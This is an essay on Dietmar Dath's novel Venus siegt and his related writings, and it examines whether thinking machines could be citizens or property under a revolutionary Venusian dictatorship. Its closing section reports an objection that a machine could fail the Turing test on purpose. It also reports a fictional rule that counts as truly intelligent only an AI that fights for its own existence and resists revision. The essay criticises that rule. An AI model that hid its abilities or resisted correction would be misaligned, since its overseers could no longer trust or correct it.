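# Dietmar Dath's novel Venus siegt and political rights for artificial intelligences

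## Dath's argument for socialism with machines, 2008 to 2014

*Venus siegt* ("Venus wins") is a science fiction novel by the German writer Dietmar Dath. The small publisher Hablizel brought it out in 2015, and a new edition with a long sequel followed in 2016. It is set on a Venus that has thrown off rule from Earth. The revolutionary government officially aims for equality among humans, robots and network intelligences (artificial minds that exist in computer networks), but it turns into a dictatorship. The novel therefore deals with political rights for artificial intelligences, meaning a recognised share in governing: a voice in decisions, access to office and protection against the state. Dath had been writing about machines and socialism for years before the novel, but his political essays mostly treated machines as things that people own.

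Dath, born in 1970 in Rheinfelden near Freiburg, studied physics and literature at the University of Freiburg. He was chief editor of the music magazine Spex from 1998 to 2000 and an editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung from 2001 to 2007 and again from 2011, according to *Dietmar Dath*, a short biography from the art exhibition documenta. At the newspaper he worked for the feuilleton, the arts and ideas section. He is an avowed Marxist, and told Der Spiegel in January 2009 that he wanted to abolish capitalism entirely. Vedder, in *Dietmar Dath*, an entry in a critical lexicon of contemporary German literature, sees a turn in his writing around 2005, when Dath moved from a small Berlin press to the large literary publisher Suhrkamp. His earlier books presupposed a knowledge of pop culture, while in the later ones he tried to popularise Marxist-Leninist ideas by joining them to modern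 natural science.

### Why machines have not ended scarcity

Dath (2008) makes his political argument most directly in *Maschinenwinter* ("machine winter"), a short polemic of 34 chapters. He begins by arguing that society is arranged irrationally and for that reason cannot work. Flats stand empty so that their owners can report losses to the tax office, and a society that builds computers into athletes' running shoes refuses old women with brittle bones a contribution towards a safe wheelchair. Dath calls such a society indecent and obscene, but says that morality is not his subject. In his view, morality is a matter of luck and comes after people have covered their basic needs.

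Dath starts from the premise that machines let people make the same amount with less labour. As people build more machines, those who use them come to produce more than they could ever consume. Dath takes worldwide trade as a sign that this surplus already exists, since nobody would trade away goods they needed to survive. That inference is too quick, because poor farmers do sell food that their own families could have eaten. Yet the people he calls the new right-wing Darwinists talk as though there were barely enough to go round, and warn those who contribute little that society can do without them. Dath asks where the shortage comes from if people built machines to abolish it, and whether the machines have frozen, with icicles hanging from the robots' arms, an image that gives the book its title.

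Dath answers that the machines run perfectly well, as do the computers that steer and coordinate them. He was writing in Frankfurt, a rich city where he said only half of the residents still had regular paid work, which he attributed broadly to machines. The figure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a city's residents include children and pensioners. He also responds to a better-informed opponent, the Paris economist Daniel Cohen, who pointed out that automation need not destroy jobs, since it coincided with full employment in Europe after 1945. Dath accepts this history but insists that owners, not machines, decide who is hired and fired. In his account, owners who modernise a factory have the power to hire everyone who is looking for work. They can also dismiss people to frighten the remaining staff into accepting lower wages, and sometimes the need to stay profitable leaves them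 little choice.

Dath also argues that ownership turns surplus into poverty, because owners part with goods only at a profit, and people who could use them but cannot pay go without. A second harm matters more for his later fiction. In his account, modern societies use wage labour to decide who belongs. If only those who work count as members, and production no longer needs everybody's work, some people become superfluous and the rest merely put up with them. Dath expects people in that position to look for powerful protectors. He compares the situation with the early Middle Ages, when a crisis of farming and landed property gave rise to serfdom.

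### Planning, and what computers would add

Dath's remedy is common ownership and democratic planning, in which people decide what to produce through a common plan instead of leaving it to markets and private owners. He argues briefly that ordinary people could manage this, because capitalists already plan for everybody else, and anyone who survives other people's plans might as well take charge. He wants to keep the modern division of labour without its hierarchies. He refuses to support any anti-capitalism based on longing for the village, the soil or some other pre-industrial condition. The question in the blurb is how people might storm the machines to take possession of them, whereas the machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century set out to destroy them.

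In Dath's argument, computers would work out a plan for the whole world economy. Such a plan must set quantities for an enormous number of goods, most of which require other goods to make. More buses require more steel, more steel requires more furnaces, and furnaces contain steel, so a change in one figure affects all the rest. In a market, prices carry much of this information. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that planners without market prices could not calculate rationally, or could not gather the scattered knowledge that prices reflect. The PROKLA editorial *Demokratische Planwirtschaft in Zeiten von Digitalisierung und Klimakrise* (2024) recounts how this dispute, the socialist calculation debate, went through several waves in the twentieth century. Marxists replied that only conscious and democratic planning could overcome the "anarchy of production" under capitalism.

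Faster computers had revived interest in socialist planning in Germany shortly before Dath took it up. Tesch's *Sozialismus aus dem Computer?* traces the idea of "computer socialism" to a book of conversations between Arno Peters and the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, published in 2000, and names two further books published in German in 2006. One of them, by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, proposes an economy without money, in which computers add up the working time that goes into each product and people acquire goods with credits for the hours they have worked. Dath's *Maschinenwinter*, published two years later, is closer to a call for planning than a design for it.

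Computing power solves only part of the problem. A computer can calculate how much steel a given number of buses requires, but Dath leaves the choice between buses and a shorter working week to democratic decision. The PROKLA editorial asks whether a planned economy is the economic side of what Marx called an association of free people, or a device for running a technically optimised society. Dath plainly wants the former, but it is less clear what would stop his planners from building the latter.

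Most readers will have the Soviet Union in mind as an example of socialism. Göbel's undated interview *Karl Marx and the present* records Dath's view that Marx had a rich society in mind and that his ideas hardly applied to Russia. Russia's poverty may account for Soviet shortages, but it does not explain how citizens are to keep control of the people who draw up the plan, which could also be a problem in a rich state.

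In "Wissen, Technik und Sozialismus", a June 2009 review for *Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst*, a journal on genetic engineering and its politics, Alexander von Schwerin objected that Dath blames only political and economic conditions for technology's harms, as if machines would serve everyone once freed from their owners. Schwerin noted that Dath, who gives an opinion on almost everything else, leaves out nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The problems with such crops, he wrote, would be no smaller in an association of free people.

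The closest thing to a reply is in the book itself. In passages that Schwerin quotes, Dath calls in-vitro fertilisation progress where it gives women and men more control over their own reproduction, but not where it gives some people control over others for profit or power. He argues that people who dislike surveillance should make sure that nobody rules over them, rather than campaign against tiny cameras. This is a fair answer for cameras, since the harm depends on who is watching, but a weak one for a reactor, because the waste stays radioactive whoever owns the plant.

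The objection has implications that neither man pursued. Dath's whole argument depends on the premise that machines want nothing. Machines can be innocent and their owners guilty only as long as humans make every decision to hire, fire, watch or withhold. A machine with its own purposes would not fit into either category.

### Progress as unused possibility

Four years later Dath returned to the subject at far greater length with Barbara Kirchner, a professor of theoretical chemistry at Leipzig. Their 880-page *Der Implex* (Dath and Kirchner, 2012) covers the history and idea of social progress. The title word comes from the French poet Paul Valéry. Dath and Kirchner claim that every period, action and thought contains more ways of improving itself than anyone can see at first, and they use "implex" for the way these hidden possibilities are connected. One of their cases is the Enlightenment,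 which left behind tools of emancipation that its thinkers did not know about. To uncover an implex, people have to act as well as think, and sometimes the action required is a revolution.

The idea of the implex fills a gap in the earlier polemic, *Maschinenwinter*, which says that existing machines could free people from want but says little about what "could" means when nothing of the kind is happening. In the later book's terms, a society without want is part of the implex of industrial production, a possibility already present that different social relations would bring out. The obvious weakness is that if every situation contains hidden improvements, the concept gives no way to know in advance which of them are real. A failed revolution can then always be explained by saying that the revolutionaries misjudged what was possible.

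The authors take their measure of progress from Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist theorist and revolutionary. According to Ayes (2012), *Alles wird im Überfluss vorhanden sein*, a review in the weekly Jungle World, they define progress as everyone gaining more and more control over an ever richer production, while questions of consumption lose importance because society has solved them. A population fed and clothed by machines but with no say over them would not have progressed very far by this standard.

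The book ends with a sketch of the future. South Africa is about to dissolve as a nation state and join a "modular International". A network of tiny wireless machines has replaced the internet, administration has shrunk to the bare minimum, and governance has become a piece of software rather than a social and economic problem. Ayes quotes this last idea with evident pleasure. It also brings the essays closest to the novel, since software has taken over a task that people normally give to officials. The sketch presents the change as a relief from politics and doesn't discuss who may correct the software or whether the software might have views of its own.

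Critics were sharply divided. According to Ayes, Die Zeit called the book a farce and a symptom of the crisis of anti-capitalist thought. The headlines Vedder lists from that February's feuilletons include "colossal step backwards" in Die Zeit and, in the tageszeitung, a phrase that amounts to "an impostor's swagger". The weekly Freitag, however, announced a new bible of the critique of capitalism. Ayes admired the book's learning and recklessness, granted that professional philosophers would find weak spots, and wondered why the outrage came only then, when Dath had drawn much the same conclusions in earlier books. He guessed that critics tolerate social criticism in a novel but resent it when somebody argues for it outright. Undercurrents' *Theorie-Zapping* (2012) took the angry reviews as a hint that the book had partly hit its mark, but they are poor evidence of that, because bad books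 get angry reviews too. Dath continued in the same vein with *Klassenkampf im Dunkeln* ("class struggle in the dark"), ten "socialist exercises" published in 2014.

### Persons who can change their bodies

Dath's novel *Die Abschaffung der Arten* ("The Abolition of Species"), published in the same year as *Maschinenwinter*, goes well beyond that polemic. It is set in the 27th century, when the Gente, a civilisation of talking, animal-like beings, have replaced humanity. Vedder explains that they descend from people who altered their own genes, and that a war killed nearly everyone else. The Gente direct their own evolution and can change shape and sex, so being a wolf or a lynx is closer to a choice than to a fate, and species no longer determines anyone's place among them.

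Vedder reads the novel as a plea for equality, among people and between people and nature. This reading has some merit, but the equality in the novel is limited. A lion rules the Gente as king, and the few surviving humans live among them as asylum seekers or sex slaves. The new order has abolished rank based on species, but a hierarchy remains, with those who never joined at the bottom.

The novel's world also includes machines, some of which are characters. Kappeler and Könemann (2011), in *Jenseits von Mensch und Tier*, an article on science and gender in the novel, describe the novel's subject as a revolution in the relations among humans, animals and machines. In one passage, which Fritz (2008) quotes in *Die Tiere sind unruhig*, a portrait of Dath, a consciousness moves from one material to another, so that somebody who used to be a brain becomes a computer, or even a liquid, and remains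 the same person. There the novel defines a person as a sum of meanings that is capable of acting, a definition that requires neither flesh nor a human origin. The power that defeats the Gente in war is centred on a thinking, feeling being made of ceramic and electronic scrap. Some of the defeated emigrate to Mars and Venus. Many generations later, a robot on Venus brings up one of the two heroes of the novel's second half.

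Such characters are hard to place in the scheme of *Maschinenwinter*. Marxists call the things that people work with, such as tools, factories and land, the means of production, and socialism of Dath's kind would turn them into common property. This is unproblematic for a robot arm, but if a robot can think, it would mean that a whole society owns a person, which is no better than a private owner doing so. Making thinking machines members of society would undermine the abundance that Dath promises, because it depends on machines that work and ask for nothing in return, whereas a member can claim a share of the product, refuse a task, and vote on the plan. Excluding them would reverse his complaint about wage labour. He objected that people without work cease to belong, and these machines would do most of the work without ever having belonged. Together, the polemic and the novel leave open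 whether thinking machines are means of production or fellow members of society.

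## The Venus state and its citizens in the novel of 2015 and the sequel of 2016

The revolutionary state in *Venus siegt* sets out to make thinking machines members of society, and the novel thereby takes up the question that Dath's earlier books left open. S. Fischer's description of the 2016 edition, which Jungle World carried in 2017, presents this as an enormous social experiment some hundreds of years from now. Robots had a very different political role in Dath's novel *Phonon* (2001). Vedder recounts that robots disguised as humans conspire in it to infiltrate a monarchy that closely resembles Germany at the turn of the millennium.

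### Two editions

Hablizel published the novel as a hardcover in 2015. The *Venus siegt* entry on the bibliographic website Author Wars lists 300 pages for the first printing and 292 for a second printing that year. The paperback from Fischer Tor, S. Fischer's science fiction imprint, has 539 pages. Its copyright page is dated November 2016, but according to Author Wars it was in shops from 13 October.

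The paperback is labelled "Roman" (novel) on its cover, but it contains both a revised text of *Venus siegt* and a new sequel, *Venus lebt*, which is about 150 pages long. Without the sequel, the paperback has almost 390 pages, about a hundred more than the hardcover. Smaller pages could explain much of the difference, so the page counts do not show how heavily Dath revised the novel.

### From revolt to dictatorship

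After the revolution against Earth, the new government promises to end exploitation and dependence permanently. It takes harsh measures against its enemies on Venus and elsewhere. Leona Christensen, a politician and programmer, then sets up a dictatorship.

Dath tells this story from the perspective of Nikolas Helander, a child of the new elite. His father is Christensen's chief aide and holds the post of *Kulturlenker*, literally "steerer of culture". According to S. Fischer, Nikolas's life includes a love story and a political path between loyalty, opposition and war. He is a useful narrator because he grows up close to power and has much to lose by turning against it. However, he is less well placed to report how the dictatorship treats inhabitants without his connections, who may include many of the machines.

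Announcements of the book give two different justifications for the dictatorship. S. Fischer presents Christensen's rule as a consequence of the regime's need to defend itself. The German-American Institute in Heidelberg, announcing a reading by Dath, described the dictatorship as a stage that the population must go through before it can be free from exploitation and dependence. On the first view, the dictatorship should end when the enemies are defeated, and on the second, when society has reached its goal. In either case, somebody has to judge whether that moment has come, and a dictator has an interest in saying that it has not.

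The argument from defence is also incomplete. A new state under attack may need secrecy, rationing or emergency courts, but it does not follow that one person should rule or that citizens should have no way to dismiss her.

Marxists have long debated how a revolutionary state should govern before a classless society exists. Dath knew this debate well, and Vedder lists a 2012 volume on Lenin's *The State and Revolution* among Dath's publications. In that work, written in 1917, Lenin argued that the working class would temporarily need its own state to break the resistance of its former exploiters. This state would wither away once classes had disappeared. Until then, the people were to elect their officials, pay them no more than workers' wages and be able to recall them at any time.

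Christensen's government falls short of this standard, even if the threats to it are real. Her rule is a personal dictatorship, whereas Lenin was, at least in theory, defending the rule of a class. The revolution against dependence has also produced, within Nikolas's lifetime, a new elite whose children grow up with advantages.

The novel includes the case against the regime through Nikolas's move into opposition, and the publisher advertises it as a story of both "liberation and terror". Dath's politics might suggest that he would excuse the regime's actions. Vedder calls his outlook fundamentally anti-liberal, citing his demand for the abolition of private property, and protecting the individual against the state is a classic liberal concern.

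### Three kinds of inhabitant

S. Fischer calls the three groups *Menschen* (humans), *Roboter* (robots) and *künstliche Netzintelligenzen* (artificial network intelligences). Even the humans are not a fixed biological kind. Esselborn (2022), in *Transhumane Entwicklungen in Dietmar Daths Roman Venus siegt (2015)*, notes that the novel's biotechnology includes genetic modification of humans. In this, the people of Venus resemble the Gente of *Die Abschaffung der Arten*, who also redesign their bodies.

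According to the publisher, the question the experiment is supposed to answer is whether the three groups can live together *gleichberechtigt*, "with equal rights". The word therefore describes an aim, not a constitution. The Heidelberg institute asked only whether the three could exist side by side, which is a weaker question because masters and servants can do that too.

The publisher, S. Fischer, identifies Christensen as the ruler and Nikolas's father as her chief aide, but does not say whether robots or network intelligences can vote or hold office. It also mentions harsh measures against internal enemies, without specifying the punishments or saying whether any of the enemies are machines. It is therefore unclear which rights machines hold, although the official aim gives them a claim to equality.

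Groups can also have equal rights without having political rights, since a dictatorship can give every group equally little. If robots had been property under Earth's rule and the revolution had made them legal persons, they would have gained a great deal, because nobody could sell them any more. But under a dictatorship they, like their human neighbours, would have no vote with which to defend that gain.

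Citizens who want to change a government have to be able to criticise it in public, including through books, films and songs. The father, as an official who steers culture on behalf of a dictator, can limit that criticism for humans and machines alike. He could promote sympathetic stories about robots while suppressing a robot's complaint about the government. This would improve the standing of machines in society without giving them a political voice.

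Christensen's other profession raises a danger specific to machines. According to the Heidelberg institute, a new programming language is supposed to bring progress to the human population. A human who lives under a dictator can obey in public and still disagree in private. If a mind runs as software, the people who control its code might be able to remove the disagreement itself. Protection against the state would then have to include a right not to be reprogrammed, which human citizens have never needed in this form. Even if Christensen never used this power, the threat of it could discourage opposition.

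Identical rules could also affect the three groups differently. A prison can hold a robot much as it holds a human, but a network intelligence has no single body to lock up. Cutting it off from the network might be closer to solitary confinement, or to death. Voting is also difficult if such a mind can copy itself, because "one person, one vote" only works when officials can count the persons. A state that wanted to treat the groups equally would have to decide what equal treatment means in each case.

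The promise to end exploitation is hard to apply to machines. In Marx's theory, employers exploit workers by keeping part of the value their labour creates, while machines create no new value and only pass on their own to the product as they wear out. Taken literally, this means that nobody can exploit a robot, however hard it works. But Marx was writing about looms and steam engines, and a robot with purposes of its own is more like a weaver than a loom. If the revolution is to end exploitation for all three groups, it has to count thinking machines among the workers. It then can no longer rely, as *Maschinenwinter* did, on machines that make no demands.

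### Sets, treasure and topos theory

One passage of *Venus siegt* connects the politics of ownership with mathematics. It contrasts "Topos" with the Lilaws, who wanted to hoard things, possess them and help with domination. To the Lilaws, everything was just sets, or "sacks full of treasures". The speakers, who call themselves "we", replace sets with topological spaces and say they think in infinity-categories and infinity-topoi.

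Dath had tried something similar in the novel *Dirac* (2006). Vedder describes how a writer in that novel, an alter ego of Dath's, tries to renew socialist ideas with quantum theory, in opposition to Lenin's view that modern physics was incompatible with socialism. *Venus siegt* draws instead on topos theory, a branch of mathematics that starts from relations.

Two sets are equal exactly when they have the same elements, so the sack is a reasonable first picture of a set. Category theory, from which topos theory developed, starts instead with objects and arrows between them. An arrow might be a function that assigns each element of one set to an element of another. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C.

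Mathematicians can describe an object entirely through its arrows to and from other objects. They can describe even the elements of a set this way, because choosing an element of A amounts to choosing an arrow to A from a set with only one element.

A topos is a category with enough structure to do most of what mathematicians do with sets. The usual definition of an elementary topos has three conditions:

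- It has all finite limits, which make it possible, for example, to combine two objects into an object of pairs.
- For any two objects A and B, it has an object that represents the arrows from A to B.
- It has an object of truth values, usually written Ω, such that every part of an object X corresponds to exactly one arrow from X to Ω.

For sets, Ω contains only "true" and "false". The set of even numbers, for instance, corresponds to the function that assigns "true" to even numbers and "false" to all others. Other topoi have more truth values. A statement may hold over one region of a space and fail over another, and its truth value is then the region where it holds.

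Many topoi consist of sheaves, which attach information to the regions of a space. Temperature maps are a rough analogy. If neighbouring districts each draw one, and the maps agree wherever the districts overlap, they fit together into exactly one map of the whole area. In a sheaf, local information that agrees on the overlaps always fits together in this way. The German word, *Garbe*, also means a sheaf of corn, and Dath uses both meanings in the passage, where "our sheaves" plough up the earth from which the Lilaws grew.

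Roughly speaking, an infinity-topos uses sheaves of spaces where an ordinary topos uses sheaves of sets. Two elements of a set are either the same or different, but two points in a space may be joined by a path, or by several paths that can be deformed into one another. Infinity-categories keep track of these paths, the deformations between them, and so on at every higher level. Replacing sets with spaces is therefore a fair short description of real mathematics.

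The link with property is partly in the text, since the speakers themselves associate sets with hoarding and possession. The conclusion that ownership would lose its central place in a society of different intelligences requires further interpretation. On this reading, a robot would count under the Lilaws as an item in somebody's sack, whereas under Topos what it does with and for others would matter. The robot would then be a member of society rather than a means of production. The passage suggests but does not settle that Topos is the new programming language. If it is, the regime would have built this view of the world into its software.

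The contrast is weaker mathematically than it sounds. Sets and the functions between them form a topos, so topos theory generalises the world of sets rather than replacing it. Belonging to a set is also quite unlike being owned. The number 2 belongs to both the even numbers and the primes, whereas a coin in one sack cannot also be in another.

The political conclusion does not follow from the mathematics either. Describing robots by their relations would not make those relations equal, since master and slave are also defined by a relation, as are dictator and subject. The passage is better understood as a metaphor for a society without hoarding, and it does not explain how power is distributed.

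### Venus lebt

The sequel is set long after Nikolas's death. According to S. Fischer, something unforeseeable develops out of what he left behind, deciding old struggles and solving deadly riddles. The publisher says the longer edition tells Dath's futuristic history of socialism to its end. The 2015 edition covers the revolution, the dictatorship and Nikolas's part in them, but not this resolution.

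If the leaders of a revolutionary state justify present sacrifices by a future they claim to foresee, an unforeseeable outcome is an odd ending for a story about that state. It fits better with the hidden possibilities of *Der Implex*. But a good result in the distant future would not show that the dictatorship had been necessary. Nikolas also spent part of his life in opposition, so his legacy may owe as much to his resistance as to the order he grew up in. The publisher does not reveal which side wins the old struggles, or what rights the robots and network intelligences have at the end.

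## How reviewers and scholars have read the book since 2015

### Reviews and a prize nomination

The first newspaper reviews of *Venus siegt* appeared in the spring and summer of 2015. Vedder lists Stefan Mesch's "Erzählen, Meister! Losgelabert" in the left-wing weekly der Freitag on 13 May, Florian Schmid's "Das schöne Leben auf dem Planeten nebenan" in the socialist daily neues deutschland on 29 May, and Lars Weisbrod's "Vorsicht, Kommunisten auf der Venus!" in the liberal weekly Die Zeit on 2 July. Schmid wrote about the book again after the expanded edition came out, in "Venus siegt? – Venus lebt!", published in the weekend issue of 17 and 18 December 2016. Stefan Höppner wrote "Bellum vincit omnia" for the review site literaturkritik.de in 2015, and Christian Hippe wrote about the novel for the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2016*.

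The feuilletons had paid much more attention to *Die Abschaffung der Arten*, for which Vedder's bibliography lists thirteen reviews from 2008. The same bibliography lists two reviews of *Feldeváye*, a science fiction novel that Suhrkamp published in 2014, and three of *Pulsarnacht*, which Heyne published in 2012, so the small publisher of *Venus siegt* probably doesn't explain the drop. These counts are rough, because Vedder leaves out Höppner and Hippe and may have missed others, but they suggest that the 2008 novel was the exception and that *Venus siegt* got about the usual amount of attention.

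File 770, an American science fiction news site, reported that the novel was on the 2016 shortlist for the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, which it describes as Germany's best-known science fiction award. It later reported that the prize went to Andreas Brandhorst's *Das Schiff*. Dath had already won it twice, in 2009 for *Die Abschaffung der Arten* and in 2013 for *Pulsarnacht*. The bookseller Schweitzer Online, on its page for his later novel *Neptunation*, introduces Dath as the multiple prize-winning author of *Die Abschaffung der Arten* and *Venus siegt*. That is accurate about Dath, but Vedder records no prize for *Venus siegt* itself.

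The bookseller also prints an undated line by Weisbrod praising Dath as the only relevant science fiction writer in German. The line is promotional and concerns Dath's work in general, so readers can learn little about *Venus siegt* from it.

### Defence, critique or experiment

S. Fischer advertises the novel as a story of both coercion and emancipation. Readers can interpret that pairing in at least three ways: the book may be a defence of revolutionary terror, a critique of it, or an experiment whose result the author did not want to fix in advance.

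A defender of Christensen's government would start with the violence that came before the revolution. People who condemn a revolutionary regime often count its victims carefully but forget those of the order it replaced, who died more slowly and with less publicity. Earth had ruled Venus, and the new state still has enemies who might restore that rule. If its restoration would be worse than Christensen's government, harsh measures could be the lesser evil. This argument is serious, but it depends on an honest comparison, and a dictatorship suppresses much of the information needed to make one.

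The case for reading the book as a critique rests largely on its narrator, since readers have more reason to take opposition seriously from a child of the elite than from an agent of Earth. The book's form may also support this reading. Vedder finds elements of the *Bildungsroman*, the novel of a young person's formation, throughout Dath's fiction. The hero of a traditional *Bildungsroman* usually finds a place in society by the end. In a dictatorship, that would make Nikolas an accomplice, so his education has to include learning when to refuse.

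The best evidence for the experimental reading comes from another novel, *Sämmtliche Gedichte* (2009), in which a poet tells a character named Dietmar Dath that he wants to confront the world with other possibilities until it has to follow the new models. The fictional Dath denies this and says he only wanted to change himself. Neither man describes fiction as a way of justifying a government. A novelist can also try out a revolution without killing anyone, which no government can do. But the novelist decides the outcome, so neither a failed revolution in a novel nor a happy sequel is evidence of how a real revolution would turn out.

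Dath's fiction also contains a theory of why people should want to read about terror. The letter writer in *Die salzweißen Augen* (2005) defends horror, pornography and other drastic art as a remnant of the Enlightenment. According to Vedder, the argument is that shocking scenes harden the audience against life's blows. This would explain how an author can depict terror at length without endorsing it. But a reader who has grown used to state violence in books may be either better prepared to resist it or more willing to put up with it.

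The experimental reading fits the publisher's account of the novel better than the other two. But the inhabitants did not volunteer for an experiment, and calling their suffering a result makes it sound more useful than it may have been.

### Are the machines persons?

Readers can avoid the question of political rights for machines by taking the robots as stand-ins for somebody else. Judith and Christian Vogt, who write science fiction together, give a general reason for reading this way in an essay in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz. In their view, science fiction writers take what troubles people in the present and carry it into the future or into other worlds, and it isn't the genre's job to predict the future.

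The history of the word "robot" supports reading the robots of *Venus siegt* as the working class. As the Vogts recount, the word spread from the 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.* and goes back to a Slavic word for drudgery or forced labour. Asking whether the robots are equal on Venus would then be a way of asking whether the workers really ruled in the states that claimed to belong to them. This is a natural interpretation, since Dath is a Marxist writing about a revolution that turns into a dictatorship.

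Reading the machines only as symbols of the working class leaves a good deal unexplained, though. Venus also has human inhabitants, who could represent that class without robots. Network intelligences fit the reading even less well, because workers cannot exist as software and no factory owner could rewrite an employee's mind. The reading has to ignore these differences, which make the machines' rights hard to define.

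The Vogts also credit science fiction with raising relevant questions for decades about the rights of robots as persons and as workers, and about when a manufactured intelligence becomes an individual. They do not treat every artificial mind in fiction as a symbol. Symbolic and literal readings can both be right about the same character, but the literal one has to come first here because S. Fischer describes the equality of humans, robots and network intelligences as the aim of the whole experiment.

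A sceptic might reply that people see minds everywhere. The Vogts mention a 1944 animated film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose viewers saw chases, fights and love stories in the movements of geometric shapes. (The Vogts call these movements random, but Heider and Simmel had planned them.) The warning is reasonable for people who talk to real machines. It has less force inside a novel, where human and robot characters alike are made only of words and the author can make it true that a robot thinks. Dath cannot show by this method that any real machine has a mind.

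### Whether the theory helps the story

Critics disagreed about the theoretical passages in Dath's fiction long before *Venus siegt*. The headline of Iris Radisch's 2008 review of *Die Abschaffung der Arten* in Die Zeit, which Vedder lists, called the book agonising, arrogant, full of chatter and drunk on technology, but also a revelation. Simon Spiegel was less enthusiastic in *Wenn Theorie zu Science Fiction wird* (2021). Spiegel almost always finds what others write about Dath appealing, and enjoyed hearing Dath talk after a reading, but has trouble getting into the books, despite working on many of the same subjects.

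In *Dietmar Daths Reflexionen über Literatur, besonders Science-Fiction*, Esselborn (2023) places this quality of Dath's writing in a German tradition that began with Kurd Laßwitz, after whom the prize is named, and continued with Alfred Döblin, Ernst Jünger, Arno Schmidt and Herbert W. Franke. He contrasts Dath, a reflective writer who draws on science and asks philosophical questions, with authors who mainly want to supply suspense, adventure and action. This contrast helps readers who expect a thriller, but it does not settle whether a particular passage works, because a philosophical novel can still be badly told.

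The best argument for the theory in *Venus siegt* is that artificial minds should not sound human. When the speakers in the topos passage describe a world of spaces and sheaves, their abstract language gives readers some sense of a different way of thinking. Plain dialogue about hoarding would make the political point clearer but the speakers more ordinary. Vedder, more modestly, thinks the science in Dath's novels is there to make the imagined worlds seem plausible. That is a reason to be wary of treating it as proof that such a world could exist.

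On the other hand, rights are easiest to understand when somebody is denied them. Readers would learn more about a robot's standing from a scene in which officials turn it away from a meeting than from a page of category theory. Readers who cannot follow the mathematics also cannot judge whether it supports the speakers' view of property, and have to take their word for it. That is politically awkward in a novel about equal standing, particularly one by an author who, in Vedder's account, had turned to popularising Marxist ideas. The theory probably helps to characterise the machines but makes their politics harder to explain.

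### Two scholarly readings from 2022

In 2022 two scholars focused mainly on the novel's treatment of human and artificial minds. One of them, Esselborn, examined transhuman evolution and artificial intelligence in the book. Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Esselborn emphasised how freely Dath imagines the biotechnology that humans use to transform themselves.

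Dath's test for reproductive medicine in *Maschinenwinter* also applies to the genetic technology on Venus, which is progress only if the inhabitants decide for themselves how to use it. A dictator could leave them that choice and might even encourage it, since citizens who are free to redesign their bodies may complain less about having no vote. The Gente in *Die Abschaffung der Arten* already had both bodily freedom and a king. So the transformation of the human being, which is Esselborn's subject, can go very far in a society that makes no political progress.

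The other scholar, Roland Innerhofer, discussed *Venus siegt* together with *Die Abschaffung der Arten* in his chapter "The End of Humanity's Monotony". He reads both novels through posthumanism, the view that the human being is neither a fixed kind nor the measure of all other minds. He argues that the posthumanism in the earlier novel, *Die Abschaffung der Arten*, is mainly genetic, and that Dath extends it to cybernetics and artificial intelligence in *Venus siegt*. He sees natural and artificial intelligence in the book as allies rather than enemies, and thinks this alliance between different forms of intelligence opens up possibilities without amounting to a finished utopia.

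This reading is strong because it avoids the most familiar plot about artificial intelligence, in which machines rise against their makers and one side has to win. The conflicts on Venus cut across the three groups, at least in principle, so a robot and a human may both support Christensen or both oppose her.

However, allies need not be equal. A state can ally itself with a much stronger one and then do what it is told. An alliance can also be directed against somebody, and on Venus that might include the regime's opponents. Network intelligences that watched the population for the government would be working closely with humans, as Innerhofer's reading suggests, but they would also make the dictatorship harder to remove. To judge the alliance, a reader needs to know who may leave it and what happens to those who do.

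Innerhofer's claim about openness describes the novel better than it describes the state. Christensen's government closes off possibilities by punishing those who pursue the wrong ones, whereas a reader remains free to imagine alternatives. Innerhofer also worked from the 2015 text, which lacks the sequel *Venus lebt*. The sequel settles the old struggles, so his reading is harder to apply to the version that includes it, which most recent readers will have bought. But it settles them in an unforeseeable way, so it doesn't refute him.

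Innerhofer also regards Dath's novels as a form of research that produces its own knowledge, rather than as forecasts. This seems right for *Venus siegt* if the knowledge is about concepts. A story can show that equality between groups differs from freedom from the state by describing a place that has one without the other, though it cannot show how likely such a place is.

### Dath on minds that resist revision

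Dotzler's *Fiktionale Intelligenz* (2023), an essay for a volume on Dath's work, has the subtitle "Über Dietmar Lovelace und Alan Dath", which playfully mixes Dath's name with those of the computing pioneers Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing. The following year Dath himself wrote about Turing, in an essay on language, text and thought in science fiction for the yearbook that Wylutzki and Kettlitz edited. Dath's essay is directly relevant to the standing of the novel's machines because it concerns how anyone could tell a real artificial mind from an imitation.

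Dath begins with the test Turing proposed in 1950. In Dath's simplified version, a human communicates with a hidden partner. If the partner is a machine and the human cannot find out whether it is a machine or a person, people may say that it thinks. Dath worries mainly that this test rewards deception. He sums up its most delicate implication as the principle that whoever lies as well as we do also thinks as we do. He also cites the novelist Ian McDonald's objection that a machine clever enough to pass the test is probably clever enough to fail it on purpose.

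People also make the test less reliable. Dath credits the American novelist Lyda Morehouse with the insight that humans are too prone to projection to judge it well. When somebody paints a face on an object, others begin to feel that it breathes.

He therefore turns to a different test, from Morehouse's novel *Welcome to Boy.net* (2024). In that book a machine that waits tables jokes that its planet-sized brain is wasted on the job. The heroine recognises the joke from Douglas Adams and refuses to take it as evidence of a mind. She relies on a rule set by a conference on the Moon, under which a program has true intelligence only if it says it wants to exist and can actively fight for itself. If engineers can get a different personality by changing a few settings in its code, the old one was never real. The conference concluded that "the only true human act was resistance."

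Dath restates this in terms of present-day chatbots. Engineers can change a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is, or its weights, which are the strengths of the connections in its neural network. According to the conference's rule, a program that behaves differently after such a change does not feel different, because it never felt anything. Dath finds the proposal ambitious but calls the heroine's attitude towards the waitress somewhat smug.

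He has good reason to keep some distance from her. Brain injuries and drugs can change a human personality, but nobody concludes that the earlier person did not exist. The rule is also too broad, since a computer virus can hide copies of itself and survive attempts to delete it, and its author could easily make it display a message saying that it wants to live. Whether a program can resist revision depends partly on who controls the passwords, not only on what kind of mind, if any, the program has.

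These weaknesses would be dangerous on the Venus of Dath's novel, where the ruler is a programmer. If her government rewrote a network intelligence that had criticised it, the Moon conference's rule would imply that there had been no victim, because the personality had given way. The state would therefore have a better defence the more completely it destroyed a mind. Turing's test would do little to help, because citizens of a dictatorship have good reason to learn to hide what they think, and the clever machines would too.

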